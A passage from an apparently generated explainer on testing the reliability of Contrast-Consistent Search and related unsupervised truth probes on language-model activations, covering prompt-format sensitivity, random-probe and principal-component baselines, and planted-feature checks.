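Changing the seed tests only whether the result depends on the starting point. Burns and colleagues also measured how much accuracy varied between prompts for the same task. The standard deviation averaged 3.2 percentage points for CCS and 6.1 for the calibrated version of the model's own answers.

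Mallen and colleagues found a much larger effect when they mixed prompts within one dataset. They again trained probes on easy questions that the model answers correctly for Alice and tested them on hard questions that it answers wrongly for Bob, but used only Mistral 7B. The table shows how much of the gap each probe recovered, where the gap is the difference between a probe trained on Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers.

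| Probe | One prompt format | Ten or more formats, mixed | Mixed formats with a standard final question |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 67% | −1% | 52% |
| Top principal component | 59% | 6% | 64% |
| Supervised probe on contrast pairs | 87% | 83% | 65% |

The supervised probe did almost as well with mixed formats, so the activations still contained the answer. Adding the standard final question, "Is the statement factually correct?", restored most of the label-free probes' performance. So a stable result with one prompt format is weak evidence that the method will work on more varied text.

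Another check is to change a statement's meaning in a known way. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) tests whether a CCS probe's results stay consistent when the polarity of statements is inverted. This check doesn't require knowing whether the original statements are true.

Testing with different prompts and data is especially important for newer versions of CCS that have no seed. Schouten and Bloem's method has an exact solution, so repeated runs on the same data give the same answer and can't reveal whether the result is unstable. A user can instead check for instability by examining the method's eigenvalues or by solving the problem again on random subsets of the data.

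Burns and colleagues used a version of the second approach to study how much data CCS needs, drawing 32 different samples of each size. CCS sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, but results varied greatly between datasets.

Averaging many aligned probes, as Canavan and colleagues did, can reduce errors that differ between probes, but it preserves errors they share.

### Random probes and principal components

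Some random directions separate true statements from false ones, so a trained probe has to do better than they do. Mallen and colleagues drew ten million random probes, used labels from Alice's easy questions to choose each one's orientation, and tested them on Bob's hard questions. They found that reasonably informative directions were somewhat common, including some that followed the truth and some that followed Bob's answers. The random probes used activations from the end of the prompt rather than from a contrast pair, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of CCS.

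Without labels, a user can still compute the objective's score for a thousand random probes and measure how often those probes agree with the trained one. If they typically agree with it on 75% of the items after alignment, then 80% agreement between two trained runs is not impressive.

Any comparison that uses labels should give trained and random probes the same number of attempts. If 1% of random probes reach a certain accuracy, the best of 50 will reach it about 39% of the time. The best of 50 trained probes should therefore be compared with the best of 50 random ones, not with the average.

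The top principal component is a harder baseline to beat. Emmons (2023) argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that the contrast pairs account for almost all of CCS's performance and that standard unsupervised methods do about as well. Mallen and colleagues' results agree with this. Principal components and CCS both recovered 54% of the gap when trained on easy questions, but when trained on all the questions, principal components recovered 36% and CCS only 15%.

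If the two methods produce nearly the same labels, the CCS loss has probably added little beyond finding the most prominent difference within the pairs. If they produce different labels, the user has no reason yet to prefer either set.

We can choose between two such candidates with a few labels, and the most useful items to label are the ones they disagree on. Suppose one candidate is 80% accurate, the other is 60% accurate, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 44% of the items, and the better one is right on 73% of those. Labeling 11 disagreements and choosing the candidate that is right on most of them picks the worse one about 5% of the time. Finding 11 disagreements by labeling random items would take 25 labels on average.

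### When every run makes the same mistake

The procedure can accept a wrong answer if all the runs find it, because agreement across seeds shows only that a solution is easy to find. When Alice stated her opinion of each movie review, the CCS results no longer split into two groups, and principal components and k-means also followed her opinion. The seeds and methods agreed on labels that were no longer about the reviews.

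Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may not even have learned Alice's opinion. Each prompt contained the word "positive" or "negative" once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. A probe that only detected whether the two words matched would have produced the same results.

Planting a feature like this is also a useful test for a new dataset. The user adds a word or an opinion to each item at random and measures how often the labels match the addition. The test needs no correct labels, because the user knows what was added. Labels that ignore the addition should match it about half the time.

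Repeating the opinion also makes the test gradually harder. With Chinchilla and T5-11B, the probes followed Alice's view after only one statement of it. With T5-FLAN-XXL, one statement had little effect, but the probes eventually followed her view as Farquhar and colleagues repeated it. A labeling that passes with one statement may therefore still fail on data where a misleading feature is more prominent.
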